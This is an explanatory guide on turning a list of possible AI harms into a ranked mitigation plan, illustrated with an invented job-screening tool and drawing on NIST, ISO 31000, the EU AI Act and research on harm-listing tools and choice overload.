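# Turning a list of AI harms into prioritised, actionable mitigation

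## What it means to prioritise AI harms

Prioritising AI harms means deciding which of an AI system's possible bad effects a team will deal with first, and which it will leave for later or accept. Teams usually do this as part of an impact assessment, a structured review of how a system could affect people, which most carry out before release. The practitioners who do this work design, build, manage or review the product. They start from a list, which they may write themselves or generate with software that can produce hundreds of entries. Few teams can act on every entry. Most methods for choosing among them predate modern AI and come from fields such as safety engineering and corporate risk management.

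### An invented example

A company builds a tool that screens job applications. The tool reads each CV, gives the applicant a score and shows recruiters a shortlist. Applicants with low scores receive an automatic rejection message. The company and the tool are both invented. Before release, the team holds a meeting and writes down twelve entries in the order in which people think of them:

1. The tool rejects qualified applicants from one group more often than others.
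2. Qualified people from one group get fewer interviews.
3. The scoring is biased against good candidates from one group.
4. Applicants' personal data leaks.
5. Recruiters stop reading applications.
6. Rejection messages confuse applicants.
7. Applicants who use screen readers cannot complete the form.
8. The tool misreads older CV formats.
9. Recruiters take the blame for the tool's errors.
10. Job hunting is stressful.
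11. Unemployment in the region is high.
12. A recruiter uses the tool to exclude union members.

### Harm, failure and risk

A harm is a bad effect on a person, group or society that an AI system causes or contributes to. Job hunting was stressful before the tool existed, so entry 10 describes a harm in this sense only if the tool makes the stress worse. *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of the AI framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines harm more widely to include harm to organisations, the environment and the planet. The chapter also warns that the people a system harms are not always its users. The recruiters operate the screening tool, but most of the entries concern applicants, who never chose it.

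A failure is something the system does wrong, such as misreading older CV formats. The resulting harm is that an applicant with fifteen years of experience loses an interview because the software dropped ten of those years. One failure can cause several harms, and several failures can lead to the same harm. For example, applicants from one group might lose interviews because of skewed training data, a badly chosen threshold or errors in the CV reader. Some harms involve no failure. When a recruiter uses the tool to exclude union members, the software may be working as its designers intended.

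A team needs to write down both the failure and the harm it causes, because the harm determines the severity, while engineers mostly fix the failure. For example, a team can't judge how serious a misread CV is without knowing how it affects the applicant.

Severity is how bad a harm would be if it occurred, regardless of how likely it is. A team that rates a data leak's severity as moderate because leaks are rare, and then also rates its likelihood as low, has counted the rarity twice.

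Likelihood is how probable or frequent a harm is over a stated period. Suppose the tool handles 50,000 applications a year and wrongly rejects one applicant in a thousand because it misreads their CV. The company should expect about fifty such rejections a year, and at least one is practically certain. One colleague could call this harm "rare" for each applicant and another could call it "almost certain" over a year, and both would be right, so an estimate of likelihood should include its unit and period.

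Risk is a possible harm considered together with its likelihood and severity. NIST defines it as a composite of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences. The EU AI Act defines it almost identically, as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Springlex's online edition of the law prints this definition alongside the relevant article in *Article 9 Risk management system*. Neither definition includes a formula for combining the two factors. Multiplying them is one option, but it has problems.

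A mitigation is a change that makes a harm less likely, less severe or easier to repair. If applicant data might leak, tighter access controls make a leak less likely. Deleting old applications after six months makes it less severe because fewer people would be exposed, and a plan for warning applicants quickly makes the harm easier to repair. Residual risk is the risk that remains after mitigation. NIST points out that end users and affected communities bear this risk directly. A provider that documents it has to consider how releasing the product will affect them.

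### The steps from list to action

Organisations divide the work differently, but it comes down to seven steps, each of which needs the product of the one before.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| List | A description of the system, its users and the people it affects | Raw entries, with repeats and gaps |
| Filter | Raw entries | A shorter list of distinct harms, and a note of what the team merged or set aside and why |
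| Score | Distinct harms and any evidence about them | An estimate of severity and likelihood for each harm |
| Rank | Scored harms | An order of priority, possibly with ties |
| Set a cut-off | The ranking, the budget, and any legal or company limits | Harms to act on now, and harms to leave for now |
| Assign mitigations | Harms above the cut-off | For each harm, a planned change, a person responsible and a date |
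| Check again | The changed system, test results, complaints and incident reports | An estimate of residual risk, and new entries for the list |

Scores depend on measurements, and before release a team often cannot make them well. NIST gives several reasons, including that laboratory results may differ from what happens in real use and that some risks lie dormant early on and grow as a system changes. A tool that takes over human work also needs a human baseline: the team in the example would have to know how often recruiters turned down qualified applicants from the same group before the tool arrived. NIST adds that failing to measure a risk does not mean the risk is either high or low. The team should therefore leave unmeasured scores blank throughout the ranking, because entering zeros would push the least understood harms to the bottom.

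Ranking puts harms in order, while the cut-off reflects how much risk the organisation is willing to bear, which NIST calls risk tolerance. NIST tells organisations to follow the law and their sector's guidelines where these exist, and to define a reasonable tolerance where they do not, but it does not prescribe a level itself. In the core of its framework, NIST also makes executive leadership responsible for decisions about the risks of developing and deploying AI. On this view, an engineer who sets the cut-off according to the working hours available that month is making a decision that belongs to executives.

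Mitigation is only one way to respond to a harm near the top of the ranking. myctrl.tools' *MANAGE 1.3*, which reproduces an item from NIST's framework, lists mitigating, transferring, avoiding and accepting. The company could avoid the risk of confusing rejection messages by having recruiters write to applicants. Transferring a risk needs more care, because insurance against a data leak moves the company's costs to an insurer but doesn't help the applicants whose data leaked.

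### Why a team cannot avoid ranking

Every harm matters to the person who suffers it, but a team that refuses to rank harms for that reason will still fix some before others. With twelve entries and time for four fixes before release, it may choose the ones at the top of the page, the easiest ones, or the ones a senior colleague cares about. Dividing the time equally among all twelve is also a choice, and it could leave the company with twelve unfinished mitigations. A written ranking at least lets other people read and dispute the order.

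NIST reaches a similar conclusion by considering how organisations use their resources. It says that trying to eliminate risk entirely can be counterproductive, because organisations cannot prevent every incident, and unrealistic expectations make triage impractical or lead them to waste scarce resources. It advises giving the highest risks the most urgent attention and the most thorough treatment.

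It is fair to worry that a low rank will become a permanent excuse for doing nothing. Ranking a harm highly may also be insufficient. NIST says development and deployment should stop safely when significant negative impacts are imminent, severe harms are already occurring or catastrophic risks are present, and should not resume until the organisation can manage the risk. Ranking such a harm first but releasing the product anyway would not meet that standard.

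### What NIST, ISO and the EU ask for

Organisations often mention three texts when explaining why they assess AI risks. Two are voluntary, and the third is law, although its main duties do not apply yet.

NIST released version 1.0 of its voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* on 26 January 2023 and is now revising it. It has also published a profile for generative AI, in July 2024, and a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure, in April 2026. Much of version 1.0's guidance on prioritisation is about choosing between systems. NIST suggests a higher initial priority for systems trained on large sets of sensitive or protected data, such as personal information, and for systems whose outputs affect people. The screening tool certainly meets the second condition and probably the first. The company therefore has reason to examine the tool closely, but the guidance does not help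 the team decide whether to address a data leak or an inaccessible form first.

ISO 31000 is an International Organization for Standardization standard for any kind of risk in any kind of organisation. iTeh Standards' *Risk management*, a summary from a distributor of standards, says that an organisation first sets its scope and risk criteria, then identifies, analyses and evaluates risks, then treats them, and that it monitors and reviews the results. Identification corresponds to listing, analysis to scoring, and evaluation to ranking and the cut-off. Filtering has no separate stage. Because the criteria are set early, a team decides how much risk is too much before it has seen which harms would exceed that limit.

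ISO offers the standard as guidance, and organisations cannot use it for certification. The current edition dates from 2018. ISO's *Risk management* lists its replacement, a third edition, as a committee draft whose comment period has closed. ISS's *Risk management*, the entry in the catalogue of Serbia's standards body, dates that stage to 1 March 2026. ISO's abstract says the standard covers risk "faced by organizations", which matters when applying it to AI. A company could follow the process faithfully and score a leak of applicant data by the likely fine, so that the harm to applicants would count only as far as it cost the company money.

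Article 9 of the EU AI Act starts from the people a system might hurt. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 9*, applies to high-risk AI systems, a legal category that attracts the Act's heavier duties. The provider of such a system, broadly the company that develops it and puts it on the market, must run a documented risk management process throughout the system's life. The process has four parts:

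- identify and analyse known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system as intended;
- estimate and evaluate the risks of intended use and of reasonably foreseeable misuse;
- evaluate other risks that emerge from data gathered after release;
- adopt targeted measures against the risks identified in the first part.

The article covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce or eliminate through development, design or adequate technical information. High regional unemployment would be hard to count among these. The recruiter who excludes union members is a less clear case, because misuse appears in the second part of the process, while the duty to adopt measures refers only to the first, which concerns intended use. However, a later paragraph requires providers to eliminate or reduce the risks identified and evaluated under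 the whole process, as far as is technically feasible. That wording supports a broader reading that includes misuse, and a team would be unwise to drop the recruiter entry because of the narrower reading.

Providers must first try to address risks by changing the design, then control any they cannot eliminate. They must also give the organisations that use the system information and, where appropriate, training. Before the system goes on the market, they must test it against metrics and thresholds they have defined in advance. The residual risk from each hazard and from the system overall must be acceptable, though the article sets no numerical threshold for this. The team may rank harms to decide the order of work, but even harms below its cut-off must carry an acceptable risk by the time the product goes on sale.

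These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the EU postponed them through an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026). According to its recitals, the technical standards, guidance and national supervisory authorities were behind schedule. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU product-safety law. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates.

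The earlier date applies to the screening tool because Annex III, in the copy at artificialintelligenceact.eu, includes systems intended to "analyse and filter job applications". The European Commission's *Employment* also gives an automated job matching and ranking tool as an example. If the company puts the tool on the market before 2 December 2027, the high-risk duties will apply only if the company significantly changes the tool's design on or after that date. Tools intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

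## What happens when a team is given a long list of harms

The team in the example wrote its list from memory in one meeting and stopped at twelve entries. Tools that generate lists of possible harms can produce many more, including harms to whole groups of people that a team working from memory may overlook. Someone then has to read the list and decide what to do about it. Researchers have studied how to generate these lists much more closely than how teams choose among the harms on them.

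### How a tool generates hundreds of harms

Buçinca, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *AHA!*, describe a tool that takes a short description of an AI system and builds a grid. Each row is a stakeholder, meaning a person or group the system might affect. For a hiring system, the rows include the applicant, future applicants, the applicant's family, the hiring manager and the developers. Each column is a way the system might go wrong, and combines four distinctions:

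- whether the system wrongly accepts or wrongly rejects someone;
- whether it makes the error once or repeatedly;
- whether the error is egregious or of unspecified seriousness;
- whether the prompt names a type of harm, such as financial strain, or leaves it open.

These combine to make sixteen columns. Each cell of the grid becomes a short, unfinished story. In the cell where the applicant's row meets a column for wrongful rejection, the reader imagines being a qualified applicant whom the system has judged unqualified, and completes a sentence that begins "you may be harmed because". Crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay, completed each story three times, and so did GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI.

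Buçinca and colleagues ran the tool on five scenarios, including hiring, loan applications and disease diagnosis. They collected 4,113 descriptions of harm, an average of more than 800 per scenario, and judged only 7% of them meaningless. Removing the meaningless ones would therefore not shorten a team's list much. Many of the descriptions overlap, though, and the researchers sorted them all into a little over fifty types of harm. Some of that overlap is useful, because harms of the same type can differ greatly in scale, as damage to one doctor's reputation does from damage to the whole profession's.

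Crowd workers and GPT-3 covered about the same range. In the hiring scenario, the crowd workers came up with an average of 11.1 types of harm per stakeholder and GPT-3 with 10.9, or 13.6 when combined. Pooling the two lists would roughly double a team's reading but add less than a quarter more types of harm. Across all the scenarios, GPT-3 gave more examples of poor service and lost opportunities, while the crowd workers gave more examples of legal trouble, damaged reputations and demeaning portrayals. The crowd workers gave their examples in 2022, and current models are far stronger than GPT-3, so the comparison may no longer hold, but producing a long list has become easier.

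Two of the four distinctions, whether the story described a single error or a repeated one and whether it called the error egregious, made no significant difference to the types of harm. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that the wording of these distinctions may have been too subtle for people to notice. The two distinctions still add length, multiplying the number of columns by four, and they are the ones that come closest to likelihood and severity.

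### What nine professionals made of the list

Buçinca and colleagues then interviewed nine experts in responsible AI, the usual industry term for work on preventing AI harms. Seven worked at a large technology company and two were university professors. Each first tried to think of harms unaided, then browsed the tool's output, which the researchers had grouped by stakeholder and type of harm.

All nine found sensible harms that they thought they would have missed. One had not considered content moderators, whose work is stressful, and felt they should have. A project manager who helps teams review their products said it is never clear how well a review has covered the possible harms, because some people miss the meeting and others have an off day.

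They also found entries they would have left out. One participant attributed applicants' distress to hiring itself rather than the software. The same doubt applies to entry 10 in the example, about job hunting being stressful. Another wanted to treat malicious misuse separately from the harms of ordinary use, which would move the recruiter who excludes union members to a different list.

A specialist in responsible AI policy gave the most direct warning about length. This participant approved of considering every stakeholder, but expected that a practitioner's work would become "filtering out what are the actionable harms". A second policy specialist wanted the tool to show how severe each harm was and to suggest a mitigation. This participant said that product teams have limited resources and need help setting a cut-off, so they know whether a harm is "above the line or below the line".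 Developers in the study behind RiskRAG, a tool that drafts risk reports partly from records of past incidents, also asked for prioritised risks. Buçinca and colleagues advise caution about automating such decisions, and one of their interviewees asked whose values a severity score would reflect.

These comments are forecasts by experienced people. The interviewees spent about half an hour on their main scenario, including time coming up with their own harms, and nobody asked them to shorten the list. At one minute per entry, a reviewer would need more than thirteen hours to read 800 entries once.

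Two interviewees saw an advantage in the length. One said that a "long laundry list" can help convince colleagues to worry about a product. The other imagined telling an executive that the team had found 700 legal issues, and perhaps getting a bigger budget for the legal team. This is also a forecast. The argument would weaken if the executive asked how many of the 700 were repeats. In the example, entries 1 to 3 describe almost the same harm. A team could still show executives the full list and use a shorter one for its own work.

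### Where attention goes when the task is large

*PrivacyAkinator* (Li, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which participants ran out of attention, although they were not working from a ready-made list. Twelve novices, mostly undergraduates, had up to two hours to assess a product's privacy risks using NIST's Privacy Risk Assessment Methodology. The method has four worksheets for describing a system, finding and scoring its privacy problems, and choosing controls. The worksheets are open-ended, so the participants had to supply most of the content themselves.

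All twelve participants became overloaded, and seven struggled to prioritise. They tended to focus on whatever came first or whatever they already understood. One participant, assessing a feature that tracks attention in video calls, spent ten minutes on data collection, then rushed through the rest and missed the disclosure of data to third parties. A software engineer described a voice assistant's data storage in detail but overlooked how often the device checks for its wake word, which affects how much it monitors a household.

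After scoring the risks, several participants still could not work out which ones required action. For one product, the scores ranged from 152 to 739, and the worksheets did not define a high score.

The team in the example could easily make the same mistake. Its engineers understand CV formats, so they might spend most of a meeting on entry 8 and leave five minutes for the recruiter who excludes union members. A generated list would at least show them the unfamiliar harms, but it could also give them hundreds of familiar ones to discuss first. Li and colleagues did not test which effect would be stronger.

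Their remedy was to divide the task into multiple-choice questions. The developer describes the product, and a language model turns the description into a draft design that the developer can edit. The developer then answers questions about one decision at a time, such as whether users must opt in. Some questions add a missing step to the data's path through the system, and others fill in details of an existing step. The tool selects the next question using the developer's earlier answers and a record, drawn from 10,000 news articles about privacy, of which design decisions tend to occur together.

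Li and colleagues tested the tool with another 24 novices, each of whom also used the NIST worksheet for describing a system. Participants covered 89.3% of the key design decisions in an average of 9.7 minutes with the tool, compared with 42.6% in 35.8 minutes with the worksheet. Their median rating of mental demand was also lower with the tool, at 3 rather than 6 on a seven-point scale. However, one participant said that answering the questions made it easy to "shut off the thinking part of your brain" and not explore further.

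These are large improvements in describing a system, not in ranking its risks. The tool organises the design decisions for the next worksheet, where people still have to judge likelihood and impact. Asking one question at a time stops the first topic from taking all the attention, but it doesn't identify which answers matter most.

### Two stories in place of a list

Teams also neglect harms for reasons other than overload. For *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (RAI stands for responsible AI), Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) spent about 22 hours observing meetings and working sessions at a technology organisation in 2023. The organisation had templates, training and a governance team that coached the data scientists, but most ignored this support. One data scientist skipped the template's sections on fairness and validation and filled in only the part she needed for her immediate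 task. One team completed its templates afterwards, to show clients that it had complied. When the researchers asked another data scientist about possible concerns, they were immediately told that the project had none.

These people thought the subject had nothing to do with their work. They had not been overwhelmed by a long list of harms, and a tool that showed them 800 would probably not have changed their minds. The fieldwork covers only one organisation, although the researchers had heard similar accounts from colleagues elsewhere.

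Nahar and colleagues responded with "sticky stories", short accounts of harm that a language model writes about the practitioner's own system. They wanted each story to be concrete, severe, surprising and relevant, and the set to be diverse. Their software first pairs types of harm with stakeholders, much as AHA! does, including stakeholders that practitioners would not expect. It then rewrites the stories to make them less predictable, sorts them into ten clusters by similarity, and samples from the five smallest clusters, where the unusual stories are. It rewrites the sampled stories to make them more detailed and severe, and a language model picks the two most severe. The practitioner sees those two and can ask for up to three more.

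The researchers tested the stories with 29 practitioners, most of whom had no strong interest in responsible AI. Each looked for harms and possible mitigations in a project of their own, first without any stories and then with two. One group saw sticky stories, and the other saw ordinary stories of similar length that the model had written from a single prompt. The averages were:

| Stories shown in the second task | Minutes on the first task | Minutes on the second task | New harm categories in the second task | New subcategories in the second task |
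|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.5 | 8.3 | 0.31 | 0.54 |
| Sticky | 5.4 | 16.6 | 1.38 | 1.88 |

The group with sticky stories spent twice as long on the second task as the other group and found more than four times as many new categories. One participant, who worked on code generation, wrote down no harms in the first task. After calling the sticky stories implausible, this participant conceded that a code generation system could be biased against code that isn't in English.

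Nahar and colleagues acknowledge that extra minutes can reflect confusion as well as interest. Everyone did the task without stories first, so practice or tiredness could explain some of the change within each group, but not the difference between the groups. There is little evidence of lasting change. Two months later, the researchers contacted 25 of the participants, and nine replied. The six who had seen sticky stories described changes such as stricter data labelling, while none of the other three had yet changed anything specific.

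Both groups read two stories, so the experiment compares types of story, not list lengths. It suggests that two well-chosen cases can get an uninterested person to think about harms. But the software picks those cases for severity and surprise, not likelihood, so they may not belong at the top of a ranking. For the screening tool, it might choose the story about union members and leave out misread CVs, even though the misreading would deny about fifty applicants a year their chance. Two stories like these would be a good way to start a meeting about harms, as long as nobody mistakes them for the team's priorities.

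### Listing harms before discussing fixes

Several of the professionals who tried AHA! wanted a suggested mitigation beside each harm. One asked what a product team was supposed to do with the information otherwise. The policy specialist who had warned about filtering disagreed, saying that teams focus so much on solving problems that they often present a harm together with its solution. That participant's review process asks teams to think about everything that could go wrong before they discuss how to fix it.

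Buçinca and colleagues agree that listing harms should be kept separate from choosing mitigations. They cite brainstorming research that supports producing a wide range of ideas before narrowing them down. They also argue that choosing a mitigation may take organisational, technical and legal knowledge that a tool cannot reliably supply.

In the example, a team that thinks about fixes while listing harms could miss some of the harms. An engineer doing this will readily write down that the tool misreads older CV formats, because a better CV reader would solve it, but may never mention that recruiters stop reading applications, because no change to the code obviously prevents that. Li and colleagues draw a related lesson from their novices. Teams should finish describing a system before judging its risks, because the novices who judged too early worked from an incomplete description.

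Discussing fixes early can also help, because an easy fix may be the most persuasive part of the exercise for someone who doubts it has any point. Nahar and colleagues asked for harms and mitigations in the same task, and one participant who had dismissed responsible AI as hype came up with a simple way to filter harmful comments out of the training data. The participant called it "pretty painless to deploy" and felt motivated to do it.

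As a middle option, one interviewee in the AHA! study suggested looking at which type of error causes more harm. If most of the serious entries for the screening tool come from wrongly rejecting people, the team could consider lowering the score an applicant needs, or ending automatic rejections, without going through the fixes one by one.

None of these researchers compared teams that listed harms before discussing fixes with teams that did both at once, so the case for separating the two steps rests on professional experience and on brainstorming research from outside AI. Separating them is still an easy precaution. A team can keep fixes out of the first meeting and schedule the second before the first ends, so that the list does not end up as the final product.

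### Finding more harms and choosing well

In *AI LEGO*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested a tool that helps colleagues with different jobs look for harms while a product is still a plan. They put 18 practitioners into six teams, each with an AI developer, a product manager and a designer. The developer laid out a plan as a series of blocks, one for each stage of development. The manager and the designer then reviewed it separately, using a checklist for each stage and a language model that role-played people the system might affect.

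Reviewers found an average of 5.6 harms with the full tool, compared with 1.9 with an ordinary shared document and a standard table for identifying harms. Two of the researchers rated every harm on four-point scales without knowing which tool had been used to find it. They rated the harms found with the full tool as 15% more likely to occur, although the median rating was 3 in both cases. They found no significant difference in severity. Their first ratings of severity agreed only weakly (0.30, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and they settled their differences by discussion.

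Wu and colleagues conclude from the likelihood ratings that the tool makes teams better at prioritising. The experiment does not support that conclusion, because nobody asked the reviewers to rank the harms or drop any. One of the designers suggested adding severity ratings to help with prioritisation.

Scoring teams by the number of harms they find can reward the wrong one. One team might list twenty harms for the screening tool, then spend its budget rewording the rejection messages. Another might list five, then fix the biased rejections and the data leak. The first team would score four times as high, though applicants would be much better off with the second.

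The other researchers used measures with a similar limit. Buçinca and colleagues counted types of harm, and Nahar and colleagues counted new categories, which at least gives no credit for repeats. Li and colleagues came closest to measuring quality, because they checked participants' answers against a set of important design decisions that people trained in privacy research had chosen beforehand. Counting is practical in a one-hour session, but to find out whether a team chose well, researchers would need an agreed answer to compare its choice with, or would have to follow the product after release.

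### Whether longer lists lead to worse choices

The idea that too many options overwhelm people comes largely from research on shopping. In the best-known experiment, from 2000, Iyengar and Lepper set up a tasting table with either 6 or 24 jams in a grocery store. Of the shoppers who saw 6 jams, 30% bought one, compared with 3% of those who saw 24. Psychologists use the term "choice overload" for cases where extra options make people less willing to choose, or less satisfied with what they chose.

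Later evidence was mixed. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) combined 50 experiments with 5,036 participants. The small sets averaged 7 options and the large sets 34. The average effect was 0.02 standard deviations, practically zero. When Scheibehenne repeated the jam experiment in a German supermarket, the larger display did no harm. But results varied widely, with strong overload in some experiments and a benefit from extra options in others. People with expertise or clear preferences tended to do better with more options.

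In *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload*, Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman (2015) analysed 99 results covering 7,202 people and did find a significant overall effect once they accounted for the circumstances. Overload was more likely when the task was difficult, the options were complex, people were unsure what they wanted, or they mainly wanted to save effort. The two analyses can both be right, because if overload occurs in some circumstances and reverses in others, the average can be close to zero.

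A team with a long list of harms probably meets several of those conditions. The entries differ in who suffers, how badly and how often, and few teams have a settled view on whether a data leak matters more than an inaccessible form. In one experiment in the data that Scheibehenne and colleagues collected, a large set of pencils caused strong overload when the experimenters described each pencil by six attributes, but none when they gave only one. In another, people choosing from a large set of chocolates experienced overload under time pressure but hardly any without it, although each condition had only 21 participants. Teams often review harms under similar conditions, shortly before a release and with several attributes to consider for each entry.

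Having to defend a choice may also make it harder. In *What Moderates the Too-Much-Choice Effect?*, Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd ran three studies with 598 people to find out which conditions cause choice overload. According to a summary in The Psychologist, most of the experiments produced no overload, and the only factor that increased it was having to justify the choice. A team that must explain its ranking to executives or a regulator is in a similar position, and should allow extra time to write out its reasons.

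The point at which people have too many options varies widely. UCLA Anderson Review describes research in which online shoppers searched less and bought less when they saw three or four products instead of two. Among larger sets, Scheibehenne and colleagues found no steady increase in overload as the number of options grew. These findings don't support a universal limit, such as showing a team only ten harms at a time.

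Shopping is also an imperfect guide to reviewing harms. A shopper usually picks one jam and can safely ignore the rest, but a team has to pick several harms, and ignoring the others may hurt people who aren't on the team. Most of the experiments measured whether people chose anything or how satisfied they felt, and a team could be satisfied with a bad ranking. Iyengar and Lepper did measure quality in one study, and found that people wrote worse essays when they had more topics to choose from.

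The AI studies hardly test whether a long list of harms overloads a team. The professionals who browsed AHA!'s long list never had to choose from it, the overloaded novices were filling in open-ended worksheets, and the practitioners who read stories saw two at a time. The reviewers using AI LEGO wrote their own lists. To test overload directly, researchers would give similar teams 12, 100 or 800 entries about the same system, including some harms the system is known to have caused after release. They would then record which harms each team decided to fix and how long it took to decide.

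## Cutting the list before anything is scored

A team can shorten its list considerably before it judges how likely or severe any harm is. Some entries repeat others, some describe problems that the system has nothing to do with, and some belong in a separate review. Removing these is usually quicker than scoring them. A team would normally apply five filters, in this order:

| Filter | What goes in | Rule | What comes out | Typical error |
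|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge duplicates | Raw entries | Combine entries that describe the same harm to the same people | One entry per harm, with the original wordings beneath it | A rare variant disappears into a common one |
| Group | Merged entries | Sort by who suffers and by type of harm | The same entries, in groups | The team files a harm under whoever acts, not whoever suffers |
| Test contribution | Grouped entries | Keep a harm if the system causes it or makes it worse | Harms linked to the system | The team drops a harm because it also has other causes |
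| Separate kinds of use | Harms linked to the system | Ask what the company designed the system for, and whether the user means harm | Lists for intended use, unsupported use and misuse | Nobody looks at the misuse list again |
| Check existing controls | Harms on the main list | Set a harm aside if a tested control already deals with it | Harms that still need a score | The control exists but does not cover the new system |

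Merging comes first because it reduces the reading in every later step. The check on controls comes last because it requires evidence, and the team shouldn't spend time gathering evidence for entries that an earlier step would drop.

### Merging duplicates

Entries 1, 2 and 3 in the example all describe qualified applicants from one group losing out. They differ mainly in whether they mention the score, the rejection or the missing interview. The team merges them into one entry, "Qualified applicants from one group lose interviews because the tool scores them lower", and keeps the original wordings underneath.

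Entry 7 also involves qualified people losing out, but it stays separate because applicants who use screen readers can't complete the form. They never receive a score, so fairer scoring would not help them.

Merging by hand works for twelve entries, but a list of 800 has 319,600 pairs to compare. Software can suggest likely duplicates. It converts each entry into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, and then measures how close each pair is. Someone chooses how close two entries must be to count as duplicates.

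No threshold suits every list. In *ExploreGen*, Herdel, Šćepanović and colleagues (2024) used embeddings to match possible uses of facial recognition with research papers. They tried four thresholds and chose the strictest after checking by hand that the matched papers discussed the uses. A team merging harms could check a sample of its own pairs in the same way. It should expect some false matches, because "the tool rejects qualified applicants" and "the tool accepts unqualified applicants" share most of their words but describe harm to different people.

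People can also merge entries that should stay separate. When Herdel and colleagues compared their list with uses described in earlier research, they counted "detect fatigue in individuals" as a match for a system that detects tired drivers. That was reasonable for checking the list's coverage. But merging the same two entries on a list of harms could keep only the harm to drivers and drop the harm to warehouse workers whose employer uses the software to watch for tiredness.

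### Grouping what remains

Putting similar entries in groups helps reviewers spot remaining duplicates and notice which affected people are missing, though it removes nothing by itself. The groups should reflect who is harmed. Entry 5, that recruiters stop reading applications, belongs with the harms to applicants, even though it describes what recruiters do.

A team can borrow an existing classification of types of harm. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) has nine main categories and 69 sub-categories, based partly on a public repository of more than 1,500 incidents and issues. Volunteers classified cases from the repository separately, compared their answers and revised the definitions where they had disagreed. A team should do the same with a few of its own entries before dividing up the work.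 For only twelve entries, the nine main categories are enough, since 69 would leave almost every entry alone in its group.

### Farsight

*Farsight* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that groups harms while someone is still writing a prompt, the instructions that turn a general language model into a particular application. The tool has three parts, each requiring more of the user than the last.

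The simplest is an alert symbol. Each time the user runs the prompt, Farsight compares its embedding with those of more than 3,000 news reports of AI failures and harms in the public AI Incident Database. Two thresholds sort the reports into irrelevant, remotely relevant and moderately relevant, and the symbol shows the number in each of the last two groups. Wang and colleagues use these counts as a stand-in for risk, but they are a rough measure because a new kind of application could be dangerous without resembling anything in the news.

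Clicking the symbol opens a sidebar with up to thirty related reports and some possible uses of the application, each with a harm. A language model writes the uses and labels each one as intended, high-stakes or misuse.

The most demanding part is an editable tree with four layers: a summary of the application, its uses, the stakeholders in each use, and the harms to each stakeholder. The user clicks an item to generate the layer below it, and can rewrite, add or delete items. After changing a stakeholder, for example, the user can regenerate the harms beneath it. A language model also assigns each harm to one of five types, which the user can correct:

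- allocative, where someone loses a resource or an opportunity;
- representational, where the system stereotypes or erases a group;
- quality of service, where it works worse for some people;
- interpersonal, where it damages relations between people;
- societal, where the harm reaches society more widely.

The user can rate each harm's severity and export the tree as a text file.

Wang and colleagues tested Farsight with 42 people at Google who had experience writing prompts, half of them software engineers. Everyone first listed harms for an email summariser without help, then for a detector of toxic text with one of three tools, and finally for an article summariser, again without help. Fourteen people used the full version of Farsight, fourteen a lighter version without the tree, and fourteen a document that combined Microsoft's guide to harm modelling with a published list of harm types.

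People who had used the full version found an average of 2.42 more harms in the last task than in the first. Those who had used the lighter version found 3.00 more, while the number barely changed for those who had used the document. The tree therefore doesn't seem to explain the increase, although users of the full version did become more likely to consider people affected indirectly and harms that lead to further harms. In a separate comparison, 28 of the participants used a version of Farsight for one task and the document for another, and listed about four more harms with Farsight.

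Participants using Farsight also had to filter its output by selecting the generated harms that they agreed with and would report to colleagues and managers. Seven raters with experience in responsible AI, four of them authors of the paper, assessed 989 harms from all the tasks. Three raters scored each harm on four-point scales for likelihood and severity, without knowing which tool the participant had used. On average, the harms from Farsight did not score significantly higher on either scale than those from the document.

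But the raters hardly agreed. Their agreement was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, where 0 is the level expected by chance. For example, three raters scored the harm that a wrong summary might do to a journalist's reputation, and they gave it 1, 4 and 3 for likelihood and 1, 3 and 4 for severity. With so little agreement, the averages could have hidden a real difference between the tools. Their disagreement is also a good reason not to filter a list by a quick impression of severity.

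Some users wanted Farsight to suggest what to do about the harms. One warned that people have an "empathy quota", and another felt scared and overwhelmed by so many harms they did not know how to address.

Later tools have added other ways to sort. ExploreGen, which Herdel and colleagues published two months after Farsight, prompts GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, for uses of a technology in 46 areas of life so that it goes beyond the best-known ones. The model labels each use as existing, upcoming or unlikely and gives it a legal risk class. It labelled eight of 138 uses of facial recognition as unlikely, including one for detecting plant diseases. Study participants generally judged the other 130 realistic.

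Filtering for realism can also remove useful suggestions. Farsight suggested that scammers might use a maths-tutoring product to explain investment schemes to their victims, which some participants found relevant and others far-fetched. One participant said that even a wrong suggestion helped them think about who else might use the product.

### Testing whether the system contributes

Under the contribution test, a harm stays on the list only if it would be smaller, rarer or different had the company never introduced the system. Entries 10 (the stress of job hunting) and 11 (regional unemployment) fail the test and come off. If the team later finds that instant automatic rejections upset applicants, it should add that as a new entry, because the system would be the cause.

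A harm can pass this test and still have other causes. Recruiters were rejecting qualified people from some groups long before they used software, but the tool contributes if it makes that pattern worse or spreads one recruiter's habits across 50,000 applications a year. The team doesn't yet know whether the tool does either, but it keeps the merged entry because at this stage it should drop only harms that clearly have no link to the system.

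Participants in the Farsight study disagreed about whether to count harms to people who don't use a product. The tool suggested that students without the maths tutor might feel left behind. Some participants considered this crucial to assessing the tutor's effects, while others objected to counting harms where the AI was absent. The contribution test supports keeping this entry, because those students would feel left behind only if others had the tutor. A rule that counted only harms to users would also remove most of the screening tool's list.

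### Separating misuse from ordinary use

Intended use is what the company designed and tested the system for. Unsupported use goes beyond that without intent to harm, as when a manager uses the screening tool to decide which employees to make redundant. Misuse is deliberately harmful, as when the recruiter excludes union members.

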